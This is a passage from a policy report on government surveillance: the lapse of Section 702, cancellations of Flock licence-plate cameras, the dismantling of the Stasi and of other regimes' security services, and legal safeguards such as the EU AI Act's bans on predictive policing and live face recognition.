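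A compromise seemed possible until early June, when President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte, a housing official, was known for using his post to attack people Trump saw as enemies. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte remained Trump's choice. On 12 June, Section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008.

The surveillance continued anyway because existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March, the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection. Companies risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse to cooperate, and keep their protection from lawsuits if they comply. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, concludes that companies have no incentive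 to stop cooperating. It calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If the president used one to continue the same collection, he would bypass the expiry date Congress set.

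Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Jim Himes, their senior member on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets, because he expects it to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). One plan is to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In a letter, 27 organisations opposed this plan (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). Senator Ron Wyden, who has opposed warrantless searches for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

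The expiry date forced Congress to vote several times in one spring and gave the law's critics more influence than they had had in years, but it has not yet stopped any surveillance.

### Flock's licence-plate network

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, puts cameras on poles beside roads and at junctions. The cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software identifies its plate, make, model and colour. The company stores these details with the time and place in a database that police can search. The system can also alert officers when a camera photographs a listed plate, such as that of a stolen car.

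Flock encourages its customers to share their camera data, which lets police search for drivers far outside their own town. It has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman and gave her abortion as the reason. Briefly's *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses* reports that the search covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, most of them far from Texas. The sheriff said his officers were worried about her safety, but records released later showed that they had opened a "death investigation" into the abortion.

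The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the search logs of over 3,900 agencies through public records requests. The logs list more than 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025. Hundreds of these searches were related to protests, including the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration. 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country* reports that more than 50 agencies ran such searches, including the Border Patrol. Delaware's state police ran nine searches in one month related to an animal-rights group. More than 80 agencies used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people as search terms, often without mentioning a crime. According to the ACLU of South Dakota, other records showed local officers searching on behalf of the immigration agency ICE.

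Flock replies in *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) that these are isolated cases among millions of searches, and that its audit logs help to expose misuse. The numbers support the first point, since even 1,000 searches about protests would be fewer than one in 10,000 of those in the logs. But the true number is unknown, because many officers gave only "investigation" as their reason. Even if such searches are rare, that does little for the people affected, such as the "No Kings" marchers and the woman in Texas.

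A city audit in Los Angeles alleged that police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that the police department announced soon afterwards that it would not renew its contract. However, the department said it objected to terms that gave Flock ownership of the data, and it was still negotiating with the company in September.

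### Which towns cancelled

At least 30 localities switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Many were liberal university towns, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts; Eugene, Oregon; and Santa Cruz, California, where residents feared that their data was helping federal agents deport people. The council in Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its contract because of unauthorised access to the city's data.

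The movement then spread to conservative areas. In late August the Republican governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida banned all plate readers from state highways. TechSpot reported that the campaign group Secure Justice counted about 90 cities and counties that cancelled in August, four times as many as in July. El Paso, Texas, shut down a 150-camera system in September.

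The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that is suing two cities over plate readers, lists 284 local governments that ended contracts between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. Nearly all the recently ended contracts were with Flock. Most officials mention privacy or public trust, but a few wanted to save money. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". The total is about one for every 18 of Flock's 5,000 customers, but the comparison is rough because the list counts local governments and the company counts police agencies.

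Some of these cameras are still running. Richmond, Virginia, is on the list because its mayor has announced that he will not renew a contract that lasts until July 2027. He said the system had become less useful now that other local governments had stopped using it. The network grew because each new member made it more valuable, so if other cities reason the same way, each cancellation makes the next more likely and the network could shrink quickly.

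### Whether the cameras and the data went

Nantucket, Massachusetts, removed its cameras immediately after the vote, but other places found removal harder. In the city of Plymouth, police had wrongly stopped a journalist and his wife after tracking their car for days. The council cancelled Flock's contract on 22 September 2026, and the next day the police closed their accounts and notified the company. After more than a week without a reply from Flock's headquarters, the police chief had the cameras unplugged. Feder (2026), the journalist who was stopped, reports in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that the cameras were still on their poles a month after the vote because Flock owns them.

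Henrico County, Virginia, sent its own workers to take down more than 120 Flock cameras after the company failed to remove them. TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county* adds that the poles remain. In Evanston, Illinois, local newspapers reported in 2025 that Flock had put cameras back up without permission after the city cancelled its contract, and that the city covered them with plastic.

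The recordings should disappear sooner than the cameras. *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Flock deletes images after a set period, which was 30 days by default until August 2026 and is now seven. South Windsor, Connecticut, ordered its data purged rather than wait. Deletion does not remove copies that officers have already saved in case files or passed to other agencies, and residents have no easy way to check that the rest is gone.

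A town that gives up its cameras achieves less if its neighbours keep theirs. The city of Newburgh, New York, cancelled its cameras, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh did not, so people who drive from one to the other still appear in the database. The cameras that El Paso and Henrico County gave up amount to about 0.3% of those the Texas officer searched.

According to breached.company, some cities have cancelled Flock and then hired Axon, which also makes Tasers and police body cameras, for a similar product. The Institute for Justice leaves such switches out of its list, so they are easy to overlook. Other councils have refused a substitute. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras when it dropped Flock's, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's days before the city's Flock contract ran out.

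### How complete the withdrawals were

| System | What happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's risk scores | Police ended them in 2019 | Full reversal |
| Santa Cruz's crime forecasts | Police stopped in 2017, council banned them in 2020 | Full reversal |
| Los Angeles's prediction programmes | Police ended them in 2019 and 2020 | Replacement by a less automated method |
| Bulk telephone records | Congress ended collection in 2015, and the successor expired in 2020 | Replacement, then full reversal |
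| Face recognition in New Orleans | Council banned it in 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 | Return, with limits |
| Face recognition in Virginia | Legislature restricted it in 2021 and loosened the rules in 2022 | Return, with limits |
| Section 702 | Law lapsed in June 2026 | Collection continues |
| Flock | Hundreds of local governments cancelled | Removal in many places, replacement in some |

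In most of the full reversals, officials gave up a tool that had not worked well. Chicago's scores did not reduce shootings, and the telephone records almost never helped an investigation. It also mattered that someone outside the programme had published the evidence, whether an inspector general, an oversight board or Snowden. Where police or intelligence agencies could argue that a tool was useful, as with face recognition and Section 702, they usually kept it or got it back.

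Flock is the main exception. Many police chiefs think its cameras help solve crimes, yet large numbers of towns have cancelled their contracts. Residents could read the search logs and see the cameras on their own streets, and a council could act without waiting for Congress. Contracts also come up for renewal, so a council or police chief could end one by letting it expire, as the police chief in Westland, Michigan, did. Section 702 surveillance isn't visible on the street, and only Congress or the courts can end it.

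These cases probably make successful withdrawal look more common than it is. News outlets report cancellations but usually not quiet renewals. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) describes one council that kept its cameras, in Dunwoody, Georgia, but nobody publishes a full list of renewals. Both groups that count cancellations campaign against the cameras, and their totals leave out towns that signed up for the first time. The headlines would look much the same even if more towns were joining Flock than leaving it.

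It is also too early to know how many cancellations will last. Face recognition returned after 12 months in Virginia and after 19 months in New Orleans. More than half of the listed cancellations probably date from August 2026 or later. A rise in crime or one notorious unsolved murder could change many councils' minds.

None of these cases was more than "hard to reverse", the first grade of irreversibility. Withdrawal took anywhere from one council meeting to nearly seven years, but it happened through ordinary politics wherever a majority of lawmakers or the police leadership clearly wanted it. In Virginia and New Orleans, elected politicians brought face recognition back by public vote, and they could vote it out again. Section 702 comes closest to an exception, but Congress wrote the rule that lets collection continue after the law expires. It would become an exception if Congress refused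 to renew the programme, the president continued it by executive order, and the courts did not stop him.

The live alerts in New Orleans are a more worrying sign than either repeal. The council had set limits, but for about two years the police used a system that went beyond them without telling the public. People learned about it because a newspaper could investigate the police and publish its findings, which a police state would not allow.

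## What happens to surveillance systems after a regime falls

People living under a police state cannot let its camera contracts expire or read its search logs in a newspaper, so they usually have to remove the government before they can end its surveillance. Even then, the surveillance may continue. A ruler can flee in an afternoon, but closing down the surveillance apparatus (its staff, equipment and data) takes months or years, and the effects on the people who were watched can last for decades. East Germany is the best-documented case of the collapse, the closure and the lasting effects.

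### How East Germans closed the Stasi

On 6 November 1989, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, gave the first order to destroy documents in the Stasi's district offices. Employees at the Berlin headquarters soon began destroying papers too, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Shredded Stasi Files at Stasi Headquarters in Berlin-Lichtenberg (1990s)*.

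Rumours of this spread, and on 4 December citizens occupied the offices in Erfurt, Leipzig and Rostock. In Erfurt the artist Gabriele Stötzer and other women demanded to be let in, and the officers opened the door. She told DW that the police, army and Stasi were still armed. The women argued that files about them were their property. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *December 4, 1989* recounts that about 30 people entered the Leipzig building that evening after talks with senior officers and stopped the destruction.

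The Stasi's Berlin headquarters kept working for another six weeks. The new head of government, Hans Modrow, set up two replacement services, one for foreign intelligence and one for domestic security. Many East Germans saw these as the Stasi under new names, and about 20,000 of them demonstrated outside parliament on 11 January 1990, according to The Berliner's *The storming of the Stasi headquarters on January 15 1990*. Four days later, several thousand people stormed the headquarters. The officers on duty did not resist, but they and their colleagues had been removing and destroying files since late November.

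The occupiers wanted to end the Stasi but keep its records. These aims conflicted, because any file that could be used to convict an officer could also help a future government find the dissidents it described. Politicians in both German states wanted to seal the files, partly because they feared revenge against informers. In September 1990 activists occupied part of the old headquarters again and went on hunger strike to keep the files open.

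In 1991, the united German parliament passed the Stasi Records Act, which lets anyone ask whether the Stasi kept a file on them, read it, and learn the real names of the informers who reported on them. Former officers and informers get much less access. Nobody may use information about victims to harm them, and intelligence services may use victims' files only in narrow cases. Public employers could check whether their staff had worked for the Stasi. People have since made more than three million requests to see their own files.

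Some of the damage will probably never be repaired. Archive workers have spent 30 years matching scraps of torn paper by colour and handwriting. They have reassembled the contents of about 500 sacks, and 15,500 sacks remain, according to The Independent. At that pace, the rest would take more than 900 years.

The East German state disappeared, an advantage that few countries share. West Germany had its own police, courts and civil service, so the new government did not need the Stasi's officers.

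In March 2011, weeks after Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak resigned, crowds stormed the offices of State Security, his main domestic intelligence agency, and found heaps of shredded paper. The interior minister dissolved the agency ten days later. Its replacement kept many of the same officers and resumed much of the old work after the army took power in 2013.

### What the informers left behind

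The Stasi closed within months of the regime's fall, but its effects on people could still be measured 20 years later. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examined whether East Germans from places with more informers ended up less trusting and poorer. In the 1980s, informers who actively spied on people made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties.

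A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Berlin set almost every other policy, but the Stasi office in each of East Germany's 15 districts decided how heavily to recruit. Neighbouring counties in different districts could be alike in most ways and still have quite different numbers of informers.

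The researchers compared such pairs. They also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, which removes the influence of local reasons for recruiting more informers. They then followed people who had lived in these counties in 1989, including those who later moved away. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in informers, about 14 more per 10,000 residents.

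| Outcome | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 2003 and 2008 | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 2005 and 2009 | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1990s and 2000s | 1.4 points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1990s and 2000s | 1.6 points lower |
| Monthly income of those working | 1991 to 2010 | €84 lower, or about 5% |

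If the income effect is proportional to the number of informers, people from an average county earned roughly €150 a month less than people from the least watched county. Education seems to explain much of the loss. The Stasi could keep a student it distrusted out of university, and people who trust others less may invest less in their schooling.

The design is strong but cannot rule out every other explanation. A district with a zealous Stasi chief may also have had zealous party officials who blocked more careers, and the study would then attribute their effect to informers. Lichter and colleagues reply that districts could not make laws and that East Germany drew their borders rather haphazardly in 1952. They also found no significant differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s. But that check covers few counties and could easily have missed a difference of a quarter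 of a standard deviation.

Cameras might damage trust less than the Stasi's informers did. The informers were colleagues, neighbours and friends, so learning about them gave people a reason to distrust those they relied on. Xu's experiment with Chinese students also suggests this difference. But digital surveillance could harm careers just as much, since a computer can bar people from universities and jobs at least as easily as an officer with a paper file.

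### Successors who inherited the tools

When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they took over databases that the United States and its allies had paid for. One of them, which the Afghan government used to pay its soldiers and police, held about half a million records. MIT Technology Review reported that each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of the person's father, uncles and grandfathers, and the names of two tribal elders who had vouched for them. The database's designers wanted to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. The Taliban could use the same fields to identify enemies and the relatives who might be hiding them.

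The Taliban also captured hand-held scanners that read fingerprints, irises and faces. It is unclear how much use they made of all this. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and soldiers by June 2023, but the killers could also have identified their victims through neighbours or old payrolls, and nobody knows how many of the killings began with a database search.

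The Taliban wanted more surveillance after they took power. In 2023 their interior ministry told Reuters that it might adapt a plan for city cameras that the Americans had drawn up before leaving. Kabul's police told the BBC that they had 90,000 cameras by early 2025, up from 850 before the takeover. So a harsher regime inherited a plan, some equipment and a great deal of data from the one that fell, and paid for the expansion.

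When Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria collapsed on 8 December 2024, people rushed into prisons and intelligence offices to look for missing relatives. Officers had burned some files before fleeing. Looters took others, and families carried off papers that might show what had happened to a son or brother. In Leipzig, the citizens who entered the building had set up a committee that same night to secure the files, but almost nobody guarded the files in Damascus in the first days. As a result, evidence of past crimes vanished, and lists of informers may have passed to people who wanted revenge.

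Syria's new authorities formally dissolved Assad's security agencies in January 2025, but they had already appointed their own intelligence chief. That May, the interior ministry said the old services had listed more than eight million people as wanted, almost a third of Syrians. Guards at borders and checkpoints may keep using such a list after the agency that wrote it is gone, until someone cancels the entries.

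### Bangladesh and Hungary since their elections

Bangladesh has had two changes of government since Sheikh Hasina fled in August 2024, which makes it a good test of whether reform lasts. Her government intercepted communications mainly through the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC). The non-profit Tech Global Institute found that the state spent over $190 million on surveillance technology between 2015 and 2025. The NTMC accounted for nearly $90 million of it, according to Dhaka Stream, and bought equipment for reading internet traffic and extracting data from phones.

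Much of the surveillance system is inside private companies. Shahzeb Mahmood of Tech Global Institute explains in The Daily Star's *How Bangladesh has been building a digital police state* that Bangladesh's 4G licence requires operators to give security agencies real-time access to user information and let them intercept data in bulk. Closing an agency does not remove that access, because the next agency can use the same connection.

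The interim government that followed Hasina dismissed the NTMC's chief, who was later arrested along with the head of the police Special Branch, according to *Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025), a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The laws did not change. A year after Hasina's fall, Mahmood saw no meaningful effort to dismantle the system.

In December 2025 the interim government approved an ordinance that abolished the NTMC. The state news agency BSS reported that a new Centre for Information Support, under the home ministry, would give technical help with lawful interception but would not conduct surveillance. The government had allowed only ten days for public comment on the draft, then changed it without consulting anyone again. The Global Network Initiative complained in its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* that the final text was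 still not public.

The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, whose members Hasina's police had arrested in large numbers, took office in February 2026. On 9 April parliament passed its own version of the telecoms changes by voice vote without objection, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026). Eight human rights organisations say the act kept broad interception powers and removed many of the ordinance's oversight and transparency rules, according to CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws*. It is unclear whether the new centre has taken over the NTMC's staff and equipment. Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) reported little public sign of a wider review more than five months into the new government's term. In November campaigners were still asking the government to restore the lost safeguards.

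The Nationalists had been among the targets of these tools, so they had an obvious reason to dislike them. But a party that has just won power gains the most from them, and it can tell itself that it will use them better.

Hungary is the clearest recent test involving AI. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition for any minor offence, even jaywalking. Until then, police could use it only for offences that carried a possible jail term, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. People saw face-recognition vans at the Pride events in Budapest and Pécs that year. Hungary was not a police state, since the opposition could still win an election, as Péter Magyar's Tisza party did in 2026.

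The new parliament acted quickly on some of what it had inherited. On 30 June it voted to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's party had created to target journalists, academics and civic groups with foreign funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). Euronews' *A parlament megszavazta a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal bezárását és az ügynökakták megnyitását* (2026) reports that parliament also voted that day to open the files on agents of the communist-era secret police. Germany had opened its equivalent files more than 34 years earlier. In October parliament softened the "child protection" law on which Orbán had based the Pride ban, but human rights groups said in Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) that important gaps remained.

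The power to use face recognition has been slower to go. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European legal group that supports civic organisations, treats the change of government as a chance to push for repeal and prepares for lawsuits in case the law stays. It is not clear that the October vote affected this power. Reform of secret surveillance is also unfinished. Hüttl (2026), in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik, ahol a titkosszolgálat sem*, calls the new government's promise to restore checks on power a rare chance to prevent the political use of such surveillance.

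No government that came to power in 2025 or 2026 is clearly known to have dismantled an AI surveillance system it inherited. Magyar's government has been in power for only months, and abolishing an office with a bad reputation is easier than taking a tool away from the police. These cases support the sixth premise better on willingness than on ability, because new governments often did not want to give up what they inherited, but there is little sign that any seriously tried to and found it impossible.

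### Paper files and digital copies

In February 1990, East Germany's Central Round Table, where the government negotiated with the opposition, agreed to destroy the magnetic tapes that held the Stasi's digital records. Its members feared that a new secret service could use the tapes to find people quickly. They kept most of the paper records, which such a service would have had to search by hand.

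Even then, copies survived. In the late 1990s archivists decoded duplicate tapes from the foreign intelligence branch, which had received permission to dissolve itself and had destroyed most of its files. The CIA had also obtained microfilm of the branch's card index, and later gave Germany copies of the German entries. Both sets of data helped historians and prosecutors, but a list of dissidents could survive in the same way.

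Surveillance records are far easier to copy now than they were when the East German regime fell. The Stasi's surviving records fill 111 kilometres of shelves. A face-recognition system that stores 512 four-byte numbers for each face needs about two kilobytes per person, so the data for all 16 million East Germans would fit into 33 gigabytes, and an official could carry it out on a memory stick.

Deletion becomes harder to guarantee as more organizations hold copies of the data. Suppose each agency or contractor with a copy has a 90% chance of deleting it completely when told to, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is 10% with one holder, 41% with five and 88% with 20. Foreign companies may also hold copies. Bangladesh bought surveillance equipment from firms in France, Germany, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and a supplier that services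 a system remotely may have its own copy of some of the data.

A trained model also has no real equivalent in paper files. If a government deletes every photograph in a face-recognition system, the system can still recognize the same faces from the vectors computed from them. If it deletes the vectors too, the network that produced them remains, and can process the whole population again from passport photographs. A model that predicts disloyalty is worse, because it was trained on the old regime's arrests. If that regime mostly arrested people who attended a particular mosque, the model may keep flagging worshippers there even after every arrest record is deleted. Tools for deleting data and restricting access can reduce these risks, but they work best if they are in place before the regime changes.

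The greatest difference may be how easily a successor can resume surveillance. The Stasi recruited its informers one at a time, and its officers met them regularly in secret. Once citizens had exposed that network, a new service would have needed years to build another. Cameras and telephone interception equipment remain after their operators leave, and a handful of new operators may be enough to restart them.

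### How quickly a digital system can stop

Digital surveillance is also fragile in ways that paper records are not. A file in a dry cellar needs no electricity, password or supplier, and someone can still read it 50 years later. A city's face-recognition network needs power, working cameras, data links, software updates and often a licence from abroad. Digital systems can fail even without a revolution, as Abuja's cameras did.

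Suppliers can also cut a government off without a court or parliament having to act. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. But the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the report, weeks before Microsoft disabled the services.

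A new government that sincerely wants to end the surveillance can therefore do so faster than East Germany did. It can revoke passwords, disconnect the cameras from the facial recognition software and order phone companies to close the agencies' connections, perhaps within a day, without first dismissing a huge staff or uncovering a secret network of informers. Citizens would find it harder to shut the system down themselves. The occupiers in Leipzig could stand between the officers and the shredders, but a crowd that storms a data centre cannot tell whether a copy of the system is running in another city.

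Letting a surveillance system decay is a less reliable remedy. Old scanners break and licences lapse, so a poor or isolated successor government may lose much of what it inherits, and its lists of addresses go out of date. But fingerprints and irises change little over a lifetime, and a person can't replace them like a password. If the army recorded an Afghan soldier's fingerprints when he was 20, whichever government held the file 40 years later could still use them to identify him.

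## Laws and institutions that could prevent entrenchment

New governments have mostly kept the surveillance tools they inherited, so laws help most when they stop the state from acquiring a tool or collecting the data. Warrant requirements make it harder to watch everyone, bans on predictive policing limit the search for opponents, and expiry dates make a system easier to undo. But a ruler who controls parliament can rewrite many of these laws.

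### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, now bans nine uses of AI. One of the bans most relevant to police states, in Article 5, forbids anyone to sell or use AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

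The EU AI Act bans using software to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling, such as ranking a young man as a likely burglar because of his age, debts and friends. If a witness saw him leave a burgled house, detectives may use software to help assess his involvement. The ban targets the second premise, that the state can find threats before they act. Its weak point is the word "solely", because police could add one fact about each person and argue that the score no longer depends on profiling alone. The ban also generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, such as PredPol's maps.

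The other ban bears on the third premise, that fear of identification keeps people from joining a protest. Police may not use live face recognition, or other live biometric identification, in public places except for three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
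- to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

Even then, national law must allow the use, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data and results. No decision that harms a person's legal position may rest on the system's output alone. That rule has some bearing on the fourth premise because it keeps a human official involved.

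A police force can avoid the EU AI Act's ban on live recognition by filming a demonstration and searching the footage the next day. The Act classes such searches as "high-risk", although a police visit a week later may frighten a protester just as much. Police will generally need approval for these searches too, but that requirement is part of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The legal guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU has postponed those rules.

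The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company that sells one system for both police work and national security must still comply. A government could try to avoid this requirement by giving its intelligence service a separate copy of the system, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the police were using the results.

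The bans became enforceable in August 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under the bans by early 2026. Supervision is also scattered. Ireland, for example, planned to split it among bodies including its central bank, media regulator and data protection commission. The European Parliament and Council (2024) say in the Act's preamble that the authorities overseeing police biometrics should be completely independent and able to see all the personal data a system processes. A supervisor with those powers could be very effective if the government appointed someone willing to use them.

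So far the EU has lengthened the list of bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The two bans on police uses are still in place.

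### The dispute over Hungary's Pride ban

Hungary tested the Act within weeks of its bans taking effect. On 17 March 2025, members of Viktor Orbán's majority introduced a bill to ban Pride marches and widen police use of face recognition. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025) reports that parliament passed it within a day and that it came into force on 15 April. Marchers risked fines of up to €500 and organisers up to a year in prison, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

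Four civil liberties groups argue in ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that the new powers are illegal under EU law. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public, with three exceptions. Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for comparison, so the government could say that they identify people afterwards. In EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, campaigners reply that the matching is fast enough to count as live. If they are right, none of the exceptions applies, because joining a prohibited march is a minor offence.

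Civil society groups wanted the European Commission to take Hungary to court, and in late September 2025 they were still urging it to start proceedings (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026, before the Commission acted.

### Warrants and bought data

Warrants weaken the first premise, that a state can watch everyone cheaply, because they restore some of the labour that AI removes. If a judge spent 15 minutes on each application, warrants for a million people would take 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 125 judges. A language model could read the same people's messages for about $320 a day. The protection disappears if one warrant can cover a whole population, or if judges approve everything they receive.

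American agencies can avoid warrants by buying data from brokers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a similar rule for its own police.

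The Biden administration opposed the federal bill. Opponents in law enforcement argued that agencies would lose access to information that advertisers and foreign governments could still buy, and that delays could cost lives, for example in a search for a missing child. The first argument is a good reason to restrict data brokers as well, but a weak reason to exempt the police, who, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. An exception for emergencies would address the second.

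Congress could repeal a ban on government purchases of data with an ordinary vote. The constitutional warrant requirement is far harder to change, because an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states. But the government can get around the requirement without amending it, by obtaining data that the courts have not yet said it covers, which is how the purchases began.

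### Expiry dates and approval before purchase

An expiry date in a surveillance law weakens the sixth premise, that nobody can undo a surveillance system once it exists. It means supporters need a majority to keep the system, whereas otherwise opponents would need one to end it. The lapse of Section 702 shows that an expiry date gives opponents leverage, but also that collection can continue after the law expires.

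France's experience is similar. For the 2024 Olympics, parliament let police use AI to scan video for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, though not for faces. The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it to 2027 in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games. An expiry date gives opponents a chance to defeat a renewal, but it doesn't stop supporters from proposing it again.

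About two dozen American cities and counties require police to describe a surveillance tool publicly and get the council's approval before buying it. This is the best time for a review, because detectives don't yet rely on the tool and the city would owe no penalty for canceling a contract. Councils appear to approve most requests, so the main benefit is probably that residents learn about the tools. San Francisco adopted such a rule in 2019, but its voters relaxed it in March 2024. Police there can now use a new tool for up to a year before they need an approved policy, and by then they may have built cases on it.

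### Inspectors and courts

Inspectors and oversight boards exposed the failings of several American programmes that later ended, but they are easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Eight months later a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. Within days of the dismissals Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the NSA's bulk telephone records of little help. That left the board with one member, too few to issue formal reports.

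Hungary's government cut short its data protection commissioner's six-year term by more than two years when it replaced his office with a new authority at the end of 2011. The EU's highest court ruled in April 2014 that this was illegal, but he did not get the job back.

Courts are harder to dismiss, but they often correct a system instead of stopping it. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and later resumed using the technology. Judges also depend on governments to obey them. Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow's metro cameras had identified after his one-man protest, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in July 2023, but Russia had left the court's system the year before.

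### Exemptions for British intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies often escape rules that bind the police. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International studied Britain's agencies through leaks, procurement notices and public statements. It found that they appear to use AI to collect and interpret vast amounts of public and private data. The tools can probably judge people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets. The government exempts the agencies from many of its rules, and the group concludes that they use AI with few guardrails or consequences.

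Almost all of this work is secret, so what is known about it is uncertain. A minister and a senior judge must both approve a warrant before the agencies can use their most intrusive powers, and a special tribunal hears complaints. But these checks apply mostly to how the agencies obtain data, and less to what an AI system may infer from it.

Some of the gaps are old. While parliament debated a new data protection law, Privacy International (2017) objected that the certificates exempting national security work had no time limit, little transparency and no means of challenge. Privacy International (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the government had missed chances for nearly a decade to give public bodies' use of AI a proper legal basis.

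In 2023, UK intelligence agencies were lobbying for looser limits on bulk personal datasets because the limits made it harder to train AI, according to Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws*. These datasets mostly contain information about people who are not suspects. That June, the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) examined a Home Office proposal for a "light-touch" regime for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament enacted such a regime in April 2024.

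The agencies have a reasonable case. In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, the British defence think tank RUSI expects AI to help analysts by combining sources and flagging important items for a person to review. RUSI also thinks systems that try to predict individual behaviour are of limited value for assessing threats. If RUSI is right, Britain could restrict such predictions without losing much of its ability to assess threats.

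### Safeguards on paper

Some rules fail although nobody repeals them. Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez looked at this in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They chose six systems that used AI, had enough public documentation in English, and came from countries ranging from liberal democracies to a closed autocracy:

| System | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States | Reads licence plates |
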